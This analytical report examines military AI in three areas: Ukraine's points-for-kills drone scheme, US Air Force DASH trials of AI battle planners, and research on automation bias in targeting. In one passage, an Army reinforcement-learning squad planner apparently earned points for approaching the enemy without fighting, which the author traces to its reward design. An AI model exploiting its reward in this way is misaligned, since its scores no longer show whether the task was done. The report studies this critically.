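On 4 December 2026 the ministry announced that downing a jet-powered attack drone would earn five times as many points as downing a piston-engined Shahed, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026).

Units spend their points in an online shop called Brave1 Market. In June 2025 a basic attack drone cost 1.3 points, a drone with a thermal camera 4.5, and a Vampire, which carries up to 15 kilograms of explosives, 43. At those prices, a unit that earned 48 points for killing four soldiers could buy a Vampire and one thermal-camera drone, or 36 basic drones. Delivery takes about ten days on average, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* (2026).

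Changes in point values alter which targets are worth attacking. At the same prices, the 12 points for killing a soldier buy nine basic drones, so a crew breaks even if one drone in nine kills a soldier. The government doubled the points for soldiers in September 2025, presumably from 6. At 6 points, the crew would have needed a kill from every four or five drones. The increase makes it worthwhile to chase single soldiers with drones that usually miss.

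### Did the points change what units attacked?

Drone units reported over 18,000 Russian soldiers "eliminated" in September 2025, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, and more than 35,200 killed or incapacitated in April 2026. The Washington Post attributes the rise partly to the doubled points. But *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* reports that the number of participating units had grown from 95 to 400 by the autumn, which would have raised the totals even if the points had not changed.

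To test whether crews shifted their effort to infantry, soldiers' share of hits is a better measure than their number. The scheme recorded 819,737 hits in 2025 as a whole, and Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov on results of Drone Army. Bonus* (2026) lists almost 240,000 of them as soldiers, or 29 per cent. In March 2026, after the change, soldiers made up 35,351 of more than 151,000 hits, or 23 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the ministry keeps adding kinds of target to the list, but it doesn't suggest that crews neglected other targets to hunt infantry.

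Russia had also changed its tactics before the points changed. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the agency behind the scheme, told The Washington Post that Russia had pulled its vehicles back because drones destroyed them so quickly, and was relying more on small groups on foot. A pilot quoted by DT Next said that a vehicle leaving a forest would meet "basically a line of drones waiting to strike it".

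Drone pilots became a priority in much the same way. In April 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that killing a Russian drone pilot now earned twice as many points as killing an infantryman, but the autumn 2025 list already gave 25 points for a pilot and 12 for an infantryman. The hunt for pilots may have started even earlier. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just declared open season on Russia’s drone nests* quotes a Russian blogger who dated it to the appointment of Robert Brovdi as commander of Ukraine's drone forces in 2025, and who said that pressure on Russian supply routes had eased at the same time. It seems that commanders' orders and the available targets changed first, and that the points mostly reinforced those changes.

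### Complaints about the scheme

The most serious criticism concerns work that earns no points. Vitalii Deineha, a volunteer who has long raised supplies for the army, asked in a column for the Ukrainian outlet Focus why Ukraine was losing towns if its crews had become so effective. He answered that no unit earns points for holding the city of Pokrovsk or for keeping the enemy off its flanks. He wrote that priorities now come from a table of coefficients instead of the commander and the situation. A tank behind a quiet sector earns the same 40 points as one about to break through. The U.S. Air Force calls this mistake "target servicing".

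The ministry has partly addressed this objection by adding points for reconnaissance, supply runs, mine-laying and evacuation. It would be much harder to reward a unit for deterring an attack by keeping drones overhead.

Oleksii Arestovych, a former presidential adviser who is now a harsh critic of the war effort, says he heard from soldiers, whom he does not name, that crews fly 20 or 30 drones into the same disabled tank and count every hit. At 1.3 points each, 30 drones cost 39 points, so crews would gain from this only if the checkers in Kyiv rewarded the same wreck more than once. The practice also can't have inflated the totals much, because heavy vehicles made up only 29,000 of the 819,737 hits in 2025. His more worrying example is a false tank attack that he says Russia staged at Kostiantynivka, where small groups of infantry slipped into the city while the drone crews fought off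 the tanks. Crews would have attacked the tanks without any points, but a tank earns more points than three soldiers, so the scheme does not encourage them to watch for infantry instead.

Soldiers' accounts of the scheme are milder. A commander with the call sign Stun called it "a brutal game" but told the New York Times that his unit goes where it is needed and does not chase points. Others said that crews compete to hit a target first, which shortens response times but may lead several crews to send drones after one man.

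The scoring also raises a legal concern. A kill earns four points more than a wound, so if a crew could collect the difference by striking a wounded man again, it would have a reason to attack someone who can no longer fight, which the law of war forbids. But a prisoner earns 120 points, ten times as many as a kill, which gives units a reason to capture soldiers instead of killing them. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* argues that a scheme designed within the law can encourage units to obey it. That depends on whether the checkers refuse points for unlawful strikes as well as for unproven ones.

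The state has also fallen behind on paying for the scheme. By August 2026 units had ordered $1 billion of equipment in a year. In September an industry association said that the state owed some manufacturers hundreds of millions of hryvnias, according to *State owes manufacturers hundreds of millions of hryvnias for "E-points"* (2026). The association blamed a new law that requires a parliamentary committee to approve the spending.

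### Where recognition fails

The ministry says that Avengers identifies 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes. Like the old accuracy figures for Maven, this percentage leaves out false alerts. It also excludes anything the camera could not see. Russian infantrymen wear coats that hide their body heat and move under trees, and a program that mainly detects vehicles is less useful now that vehicles rarely appear. Even in clear video, Delta marks some figures in orange because friend and foe are hard to tell apart.

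Jamming matters most in the last seconds of a flight, when it can break the link between pilot and drone. Some drones can then lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and finish the attack themselves. Andreasen found that experienced Ukrainian pilots often prefer to steer by hand because they hit more often than the automatic tracker, which may lock on to the wrong object or lose a partly hidden target. Both sides also use drones that trail an optical fibre and can't be jammed. Neither remedy helps if the coordinates are old, because even a working drone will fly to the wrong place.

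### The Russian side

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Méheut and Konovalova that Russia is developing an equivalent of Delta, though she thinks Ukraine still has an edge. Russia also rewards results, but with cash bonuses, including $2,400 for destroying a helicopter and $12,000 for capturing a Leopard tank.

Russia's best-known drone organisation is Rubicon, which has about 5,000 personnel and says it struck far more targets in March 2026 than a month or a year earlier. Arestovych credits it with a clearer purpose than Ukraine's drone forces have. He says Rubicon first attacked supply routes and then cut off individual positions, until normal movement became impossible 20 to 25 kilometres behind the Ukrainian line. A Ukrainian soldier gave The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) a similar figure of 15 miles (24 kilometres) and said his unit had switched to robotic carts to move supplies and the wounded.

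In spring 2026 Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment judged that the two sides' drone forces were at "relative parity at the tactical level". If Bondar is right about the software, Russia reached parity without a finished equivalent of Delta, which suggests that numbers, fibre-optic drones and the choice of targets can make up for slower data.

### Fast strikes and a slow front

In May 2026 The Times reported that Ukraine had regained about 189 square kilometres in 30 days. Along a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres, that is an average advance of less than 200 metres. That month *Ukraińskie ataki na rosyjską infrastrukturę paliwową* (Wilk, Żochowski and Tarociński, 2026) reported that Russian forces were advancing slowly, with slight gains in the Donetsk region. By August, Russian advances had almost stopped.

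Mutual surveillance explains much of this, because faster strikes hurt whichever side has to move. Loh (2026), in *Ukrainian Drone Pilots Target Russian Infantry As Armor Has Been Destroyed*, reports that Ukraine's elite crews were hitting Russian troops at an average of 1.44 kilometres from the line, a brisk 15-minute walk. A soldier spotted at the start of that walk arrives before anything is fired at him if the response takes 20 minutes, but defenders who respond in three to five minutes get three to five attempts. This speed helps far less against soldiers who stay in a dugout. Since both armies can do this, both find it easier to stop an attack than to make one, and the zone where movement is dangerous has widened to between 29 and 39 kilometres.

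Russia sends soldiers forward in ones, twos and threes because larger groups attract drones. Some get through, but they have to gather again before they can take much ground, and they can't bring tanks with them.

Both armies are also short of men. Fedorov said in May that, for five months in a row, Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilise. Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst in Vienna, thinks the claim is reasonable but does not expect Russia to run out of soldiers. Deineha writes of Ukrainian brigades with almost no infantry left. Drones can clear a position, but infantry usually have to occupy it. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April that robots and drones had taken a position without any infantry, but he did not say whether Ukraine had kept it.

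A lack of munitions is harder to reconcile with the 6,600 hits recorded each day, although one Ukrainian drone commander has complained of a critical shortage of drones. Shortages may well decide what happens in particular sectors.

None of this depends on Delta having stopped the Russian army, and the timing suggests it did not. The whole Ukrainian military had the system by the summer of 2025, yet Russia kept gaining ground for the rest of the year. The Associated Press (2026) traces Ukraine's breakthrough to early 2026, when SpaceX cut off the Russian army's unauthorised access to its Starlink satellites, disrupting Russian drone operations. Russia also suffered heavy losses in those months. Surveillance by both sides best explains why the front generally moves slowly, but the near standstill of 2026 would probably not have happened without the Russian losses and disrupted communications.

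## The US Air Force's trials of AI planners against human staff

Delta shows Ukrainian crews where a target is, but people still work out how to attack it. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials of software that also proposes how to attack. It called the trials DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming.

The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 separate decisions. Thirteen are part of battle management, the direction of forces during an operation, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each trial focused on one of these 13 decisions. Air battle managers first worked through a simulated scenario with their usual tools while programmers from several companies watched. The programmers then had two weeks to write software for that decision and test it with the battle managers in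 similar scenarios.

### Three trials in 2025

DASH-1, in April, dealt with deciding what to do about an object once someone has noticed it, such as whether to strike, rescue or resupply it. Four companies and an Air Force coding team worked with American and Canadian battle managers. In the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reports that average decision time fell sevenfold. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate. But everyone did the run without software first, so part of the gain may come from practice. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

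DASH-2, held in July, covered choosing the best weapon for a target. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software produced 400 times as many plans per second. The wait for a set of plans fell by a smaller factor, 120. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, gave a third figure, saying the machines were 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

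All three figures seem to leave out the time a commander needs to read the plans. If each plan takes a minute to read, the human route takes 19 minutes in total and the machine route just over ten. The machine route is then less than twice as fast, because most of its time goes to reading.

Claude also said that some of the machine's plans would not have worked. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Henley wrote in the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". The two accounts are compatible because staff make mistakes too, but the software produced 30 times as many options, so an equal error rate would also mean 30 times as many bad ones.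 About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and officials said a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent.

Some of the errors in the early trials were the organisers' fault. Battle managers consider the weather without being told to, but Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the trials, said the Air Force had not given the software any weather variables (DefenseScoop, *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*).

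DASH-3, held in September, required complete courses of action, including routes, refuelling and supporting aircraft. Seven teams wrote software, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. They had an hour for problems ranging from an ordinary air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid", according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's options met the same standard.

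Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training, and they put the operators under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the programs received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot or misremembered much of it. The company with the best score had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use.

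The 48 per cent score therefore measures how well people did unfamiliar work in a hurry. The result matters because wars produce such work, but an experienced joint staff would probably have done better. The 97 per cent score depended on somebody having time to prepare the data. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

### What counted as a valid plan

War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* explains "viable and tactically valid" as meaning that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the available forces. A plan that sends a bomber beyond its range without a tanker would fail this minimum standard. The standard does not measure whether a plan is better than the alternatives or likely to beat the enemy. A workable plan can still need an experienced officer to finish it, which helps explain how one operator could describe some of the output as "about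 80% solutions" when the best system scored 97 per cent.

The Air Force judged the plans itself. The host squadron analyses the results of each trial and passes them to Ohlund's team and other leaders, and the Air Force Research Laboratory collects data on the operators. Henley writes in *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* that members of Ohlund's team assessed the software's speed, correctness and completeness at a forerunner in September 2024. This team also promotes the programme, although military judges are the obvious choice. The Air Force has not published its scoring rules or said whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

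### Missing from the published results

The Air Force has not said how many plans the judges scored. If the DASH-3 percentages are simple shares of plans, rounded to whole numbers, the 97 per cent figure must come from at least 29 plans and the 48 per cent figure from at least 21. Even with so few plans, chance would be very unlikely to produce such a wide gap. But plans from the same crew tend to share mistakes. A crew that misremembers a missile's range will get every plan using that missile wrong, so 21 plans may amount to only a few independent tests.

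The published results also omit the scores of the six weaker systems in DASH-3. They compare the best program with typical human performance, which favours the software. A headquarters that bought one of the other systems might get much less than 97 per cent.

The results do not show how the plans fared against an enemy who reacted to them. An enemy could spoil a good route by moving an air-defence battery. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a more direct test the military has planned, in which service members will face an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups.

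The Air Force also has not published results for missing, outdated or false data. The DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers added it by hand, announcing an airfield closure or a delay. An enemy would also jam radios and put out decoys, and a program that retains everything in its briefing will retain any false information too.

### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force joined three decisions into one sequence. One program proposed what to do about a target, a second matched weapons to each proposal, and a third added the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time, though the team had also had a week of practice by then (Henley, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*). Ohlund said the analysis was still under way but early trends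 resembled the previous results (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

Linking programs makes errors accumulate. If each of three steps is right 90 per cent of the time, the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the final plan is right 73 per cent of the time. Even at 97 per cent per step, all 13 battle-management decisions would be right only 67 per cent of the time. People checking the intermediate steps could raise that figure, but they would slow the process somewhat.

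The next trial, in July, changed the rules of engagement during the scenario and included problems with no perfect answer, which made its tasks closer to the decisions commanders find hard. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or validity.

### How a machine planner works

Park, Shim and Kim (2026) point out in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that people can follow the reasoning of planners built on rules written by experts, but it is often hard to explain why a model trained on data produced a particular plan.

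Many planning problems also suit optimisation, in which a program searches for the best allocation within fixed limits. Suppose a target has value *v* and each missile has an independent chance *p* of destroying it. Firing *n* missiles destroys an expected value of

*v* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*).

If *p* is 70 per cent, firing a second missile at the same target raises the chance of success from 70 to 91 per cent, a gain of 21 points. Firing it at a different target adds 70 points there. The second missile should therefore go to the other target if that target is worth more than 30 per cent as much as the first. An optimiser makes such comparisons across the whole force, within limits on range, fuel and time.

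A simulator runs a plan and records how long it takes and who gets hurt. A language model can read the commander's written guidance, draft a plan in ordinary language, or turn the guidance into inputs for an optimiser. It may also invent a capability or misread a military abbreviation. Having the model draw on a checked table of weapons reduces that risk, and Ohlund said his team saw no invented capabilities in DASH-3. The Air Force has not named the companies, so outsiders cannot tell which method produced the winning plans.

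The Army has published more about a planner for small units. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point that connects the digital map soldiers already use to a combat simulator. A leader draws a route on the map, and the simulator plays it out on a model of the real terrain. The prototype worked for a squad of about ten soldiers in a mock village in California. It can help a leader estimate how long a move will take and at what range the shooting will start. Its casualty estimates are less useful because the simulated soldiers can't take cover inside buildings or call for artillery.

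The second function is meant to find a plan by itself, using reinforcement learning. The program starts with random movements, receives points for good results and gradually repeats what scores well. It earns 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, plus 0.45 for each enemy killed, and loses 0.5 for each friendly death. Because battles are rare when soldiers move at random, it also earns 0.002 points whenever a decision brings the squad closer to the enemy. Corbett allowed six hours for training on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, and tried five versions.

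| Version | Average score | Enemy kills per run | Friendly losses per run | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.75 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 h |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 h |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 h |
| Shorter planning horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 h |
| Reduced casualty rewards | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 h |

All five finished in time, but none met the mission's standard for success, and the three best-scoring versions killed nobody. Corbett attributes this to the program settling too early on a mediocre solution. The scoring suggests how that could happen. A run lasts up to 5,000 steps, so a squad that made a decision at every step and kept getting closer could collect 10 points without firing. Killing all ten enemies without loss earns 9.5 points, plus whatever the squad collected on the way.

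Corbett now proposes to start the search from the leader's own plan and let the program improve on it. This is still untested, but it should save much of the time spent searching at random. It would also keep the search near the leader's original idea, which is a drawback when that idea is flawed.

### Three hundred options for each problem

Two companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute per solution, an officer would need five hours to check the solutions to one problem and 100 hours to check them for all 20. To keep up with the software, the officer would have to check each solution in about 0.6 seconds.

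The Air Force expected more plans than people could analyse by hand, according to its call for proposals for a course-of-action trial, which BidNet Direct reproduces. The three main remedies each move some of the officer's judgement into the software.

A feasibility test automatically rejects plans that break a rule, such as one that leaves an aircraft without enough fuel to return. If 30 per cent of the 300 options are bad and the test catches four fifths of those, 18 bad options remain among 228. These will tend to be subtle, because the test catches only mistakes its designers thought of. For example, a test without a rule about cloud would pass Claude's infrared weapon. The designers also decide how much fuel is enough and how much risk to civilians rules out a plan, though a commander might set those limits differently from day to day.

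To list the most promising plans first, software must measure unlike things, such as time and risk, on a common scale. Suppose plan A reaches the target in 10 minutes with a 6 per cent chance of losing an aircraft, and plan B takes 30 minutes with a 2 per cent chance. If the software treats each percentage point of risk as equal to three minutes' delay, A totals 28 minutes and B totals 36, so A ranks first. If it treats each point as equal to ten minutes, A totals 70 and B totals 50, so B ranks first. An officer who sees only the ranking cannot tell that it depended on this setting.

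Showing only the top three plans makes the reading manageable, but it hides the other 297. The top three may also be nearly identical, so the designers have to decide how different two plans must be to count as separate choices. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund said that the computer makes the recommendations and does the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing", and the person then makes some final decisions.

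A short list can also contain a higher share of bad plans than the full set. If the software doesn't account for cloud, it overrates a cheap infrared weapon and ranks it above a radar-guided one that would have worked. An officer could look for such errors by reading a random sample of the rejected plans. Reading ten at a minute each would take more than half the time that staff in DASH-2 needed to write three plans.

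## How officers use machine advice under time pressure

American air-defence crews have accepted wrong information from their machines and disregarded correct information, both with fatal results. Experimenters have since tried to measure how often each mistake happens and what makes it more likely.

### Two Patriot shoot-downs

The Patriot's radar tracks approaching objects, and its computer labels them and manages missile launches. Operators can override the computer, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

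On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system displayed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the crew. The crew sent an identification query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

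The Tornado had only begun its descent, but the computer's criteria covered so many anti-radiation missiles from around the world that a descending jet could meet them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had also failed, probably because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

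The missing reply must have seemed to the crew to confirm that the track was hostile, but it was already one of the computer's reasons for labelling the track that way. Independent evidence was hard to get because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

The board listed eight contributory factors, including training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised recognising generic threats more than spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules and had not been negligent, according to DVIDS's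 *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier. Two batteries had told a command centre that an Iraqi missile was incoming, and the centre ordered the launch, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. A press report in the AI Incident Database says the centre also wrongly labelled the jet's path as a missile track. The summary of the American investigation did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet.

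Two of the Patriot's 11 launches in the war hit allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with decades of experience with the system, blames much of the problem on training. He argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system becomes "a de facto fully automated system" in the hands of a poorly trained crew. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more weight on the software and on how little contact its developers had with the soldiers who used it. The Tornado inquiry supports both explanations. Tighter classification criteria would probably have kept the missile symbol off the screen, and a crew that had practised handling false alarms might have doubted it.

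The crew accepted a wrong label too readily, but the Army had taught them to, so it is harder to say whether they showed automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) blame the organisation for such errors if it instructs people in its procedures to trust a machine more than its accuracy warrants.

### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system was largely right. It recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that the plane was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues go further and write that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced this identification with their own wrong judgement.

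They treat the Vincennes case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. The label fits only loosely, because someone can misread an altitude without distrusting the machine that displays it. The crew seem to have decided early that they were under attack and then read the data to match. Correct data are of limited use if a frightened crew can't read them properly in the time available. Ding also counts the Vincennes among the accidents that software development choices contributed to.

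Both cases involved people who thought they were about to be hit. An officer reviewing a warehouse has far less reason to hurry.

### Nine thousand people and a picture of an aircraft

An experimenter can change the advice and keep the rest of the task the same. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

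In most rounds, people then received advice from either a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm". The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested, and the advice was randomly right or wrong. People could keep their answer or switch.

People switched answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This understates how persuasive the advice was, because people have no reason to switch when the adviser agrees with them. If there are two possible answers and the advice is right half the time, it will contradict the first answer in half the rounds. People may therefore have switched in as many as 46 per cent of the rounds where the adviser disagreed.

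| What varied | Switching after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Person's background in AI: lowest, middling, highest | 20%, 25%, 16% |
| Practice rounds: none right, all right | Over 25%, 18% |
| Algorithm extensively tested, compared with still in testing | 1.7 percentage points higher |
| Harder picture and less time | 3.5 percentage points higher |

People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. People who had done well when practicing were less easily swayed. People found a well-tested human analyst more persuasive than a well-tested algorithm, but they preferred the algorithm if testing was unfinished.

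The study provides limited evidence about time pressure. The shorter time limit came with the harder pictures, so the effect of hurry cannot be separated from that of poor visibility. The hard rounds also came last, when people may have been tired. Switching was not necessarily an error, since half of the advice was right.

### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues addressed that last problem by looking at whether the advice was correct. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer.

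The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and the public did so in 9 per cent. The advice was right in about half the trials, so the rates were roughly twice as high among the trials with wrong advice. After adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, these higher rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

Wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right. The cadets answered 77 per cent of the practice rounds correctly, and the public 52 per cent. If both groups did as well in the later rounds, wrong advice led cadets to change a correct answer about one time in nine, and members of the public about one time in three. The later rounds were harder, so the true rates may be somewhat higher, but the gap between the groups is large.

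Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference in errors between the cadets and the public sample, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets knew more about AI, but AI background did not predict errors once the analysis controlled for group. The public sample came from nine countries and had answered three years before the cadets. Cadets may also take aircraft identification more seriously than other people their age.

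Kahn and colleagues count both groups as rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This figure probably overstates how often the advice was rejected. Only about half the trials contained correct advice, so 45 per cent of all trials is about nine tenths of the trials with correct advice. The cadets had got three quarters of the practice pictures right without help, so in most of these trials they had presumably already given the right answer, and keeping it did not mean rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

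### Serving soldiers and senior officers

Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting program. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software (Shereshevsky, 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study's abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), presents the findings as a challenge to widespread fears of automation bias.

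The finding is about relative trust, though. If officers approved 95 per cent of the strikes proposed by people and 85 per cent of those proposed by software, they would prefer people but could still approve most of the software's mistakes. The finding is also consistent with the 20-second reviews of Lavender's names in Gaza, because the military had decided to accept those lists, whereas participants in an experiment decide for themselves.

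Senior American officers also express conditional trust in AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55. Each officer rated nine imaginary military uses of AI, whose features varied at random, on a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25.

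The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with a moderate level. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with control shared between person and machine, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with the worst outcome lowering trust by 0.31, or more than one step on the scale. Whether America's adversaries had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

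Lushenko takes these results as evidence against the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results do show that senior officers don't say they trust machines blindly. But the survey gave them the number of civil deaths, which an officer approving a real strike cannot know beforehand. Officers who express distrust in a questionnaire may also still accept a machine's recommendation at the end of a long shift.

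### Why both errors occur in one headquarters

An analyst checking hundreds of routine vehicle labels may accept nearly all of them, while a commander may reject a sound recommendation because families live near the target. The same person can make both mistakes in one day because the stakes and difficulty vary between targets.

The software's past performance also affects how people use its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people missed more of an aid's mistakes when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system they have seen fail, even if it is normally reliable. A unit that has seen a program fail can therefore become suspicious of it, while another unit using the same program becomes complacent.

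Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. For example, suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are valid and 100 are mistakes.

| How reviewers behave | Valid targets accepted | Mistakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of everything | 855 | 95 |
| Accept 80% of everything | 720 | 80 |
| Accept 95% of valid targets and 40% of mistakes | 855 | 40 |

A general warning to be more sceptical might lower the acceptance rate from 95 to 80 per cent. Reviewers would then reject 15 more mistakes but also 135 more valid targets. A commander may well think this worthwhile if the mistakes are schools. But if the enemy's launchers keep escaping, the same commander may tell staff to trust the software again, and they will go back to approving more mistakes. Reviewers can reduce both kinds of error only if they get better at telling valid targets from mistakes, which takes skill,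 time or more evidence.

### From a survey to a command post

Half of the cadets finished the survey in 12 minutes or less, and their reward was 0.1 per cent of the points in a course. No lives depended on their answers, no superior was waiting for them, and ten rounds are too few for habits to form. The advice was also right only half the time. A fielded system has to be much more accurate, and if Lyell and Coiera are right, its users will check it less carefully. The cadets' low error rate may therefore understate how often officers would err in the tenth week of a campaign.

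The experiment also covered only the acceptance of wrong advice, so it could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raises no alarm. Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike were exposed to this kind of error. There is even less evidence on the language models that now help staffs write plans. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes their effect on human thinking as unexplored.

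### Safeguards and what they cost

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control as AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Most proposals for making approval more effective take time, but some take much less than others.

Training happens beforehand, so it adds no time to a decision. The difference between cadets and the public is encouraging, but it doesn't show which part of the cadets' education helped. The Tornado inquiry found that the Patriot crew had completed their training, but that it had not focused on false alarms. Practice with the particular mistakes a system makes may matter more than a course on how AI works. Training has limits, since even highly trained pilots are prone to automation bias when an interface encourages it, according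 to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

A forced delay would probably have saved the Tornado, so it is the safeguard with the clearest support from a real accident. But that is a single case, and a Patriot crew that waits too long for a real missile may die. Waiting does much less harm when the target is a building. If software held each strike order for five minutes after approval, the number of strikes per day need not fall, because many targets can wait at once. But a delay helps only if new information arrives during it, as it would have when the Tornado's flight path changed. An outdated file on a building will be just as wrong five minutes later.

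A second review can supply that information if, unlike the later checks on the Minab file, it draws on separate evidence. In the F/A-18 case, the launch went through a command centre, but the centre acted on the batteries' reports and repeated their mistake. The Tornado board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Ideally, the second reviewer should also reach a judgement before seeing the first reviewer's. At five minutes each, second reviews of 1,000 targets take 83 hours, or the full shifts of about 11 people. A headquarters could save much of that time by reserving the second review for buildings and for strikes near civilians.

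Displaying the software's uncertainty adds only seconds. A symbol that means "anti-radiation missile" doesn't show how loose the criteria behind it are, and a crew that knew might have hesitated. The cadets did respond to information about reliability, switching almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-judged trust. But the adviser described as tested was no more accurate than the untested one, so the description also made wrong advice more persuasive. A displayed confidence level is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and test results from one war may not apply in the next.

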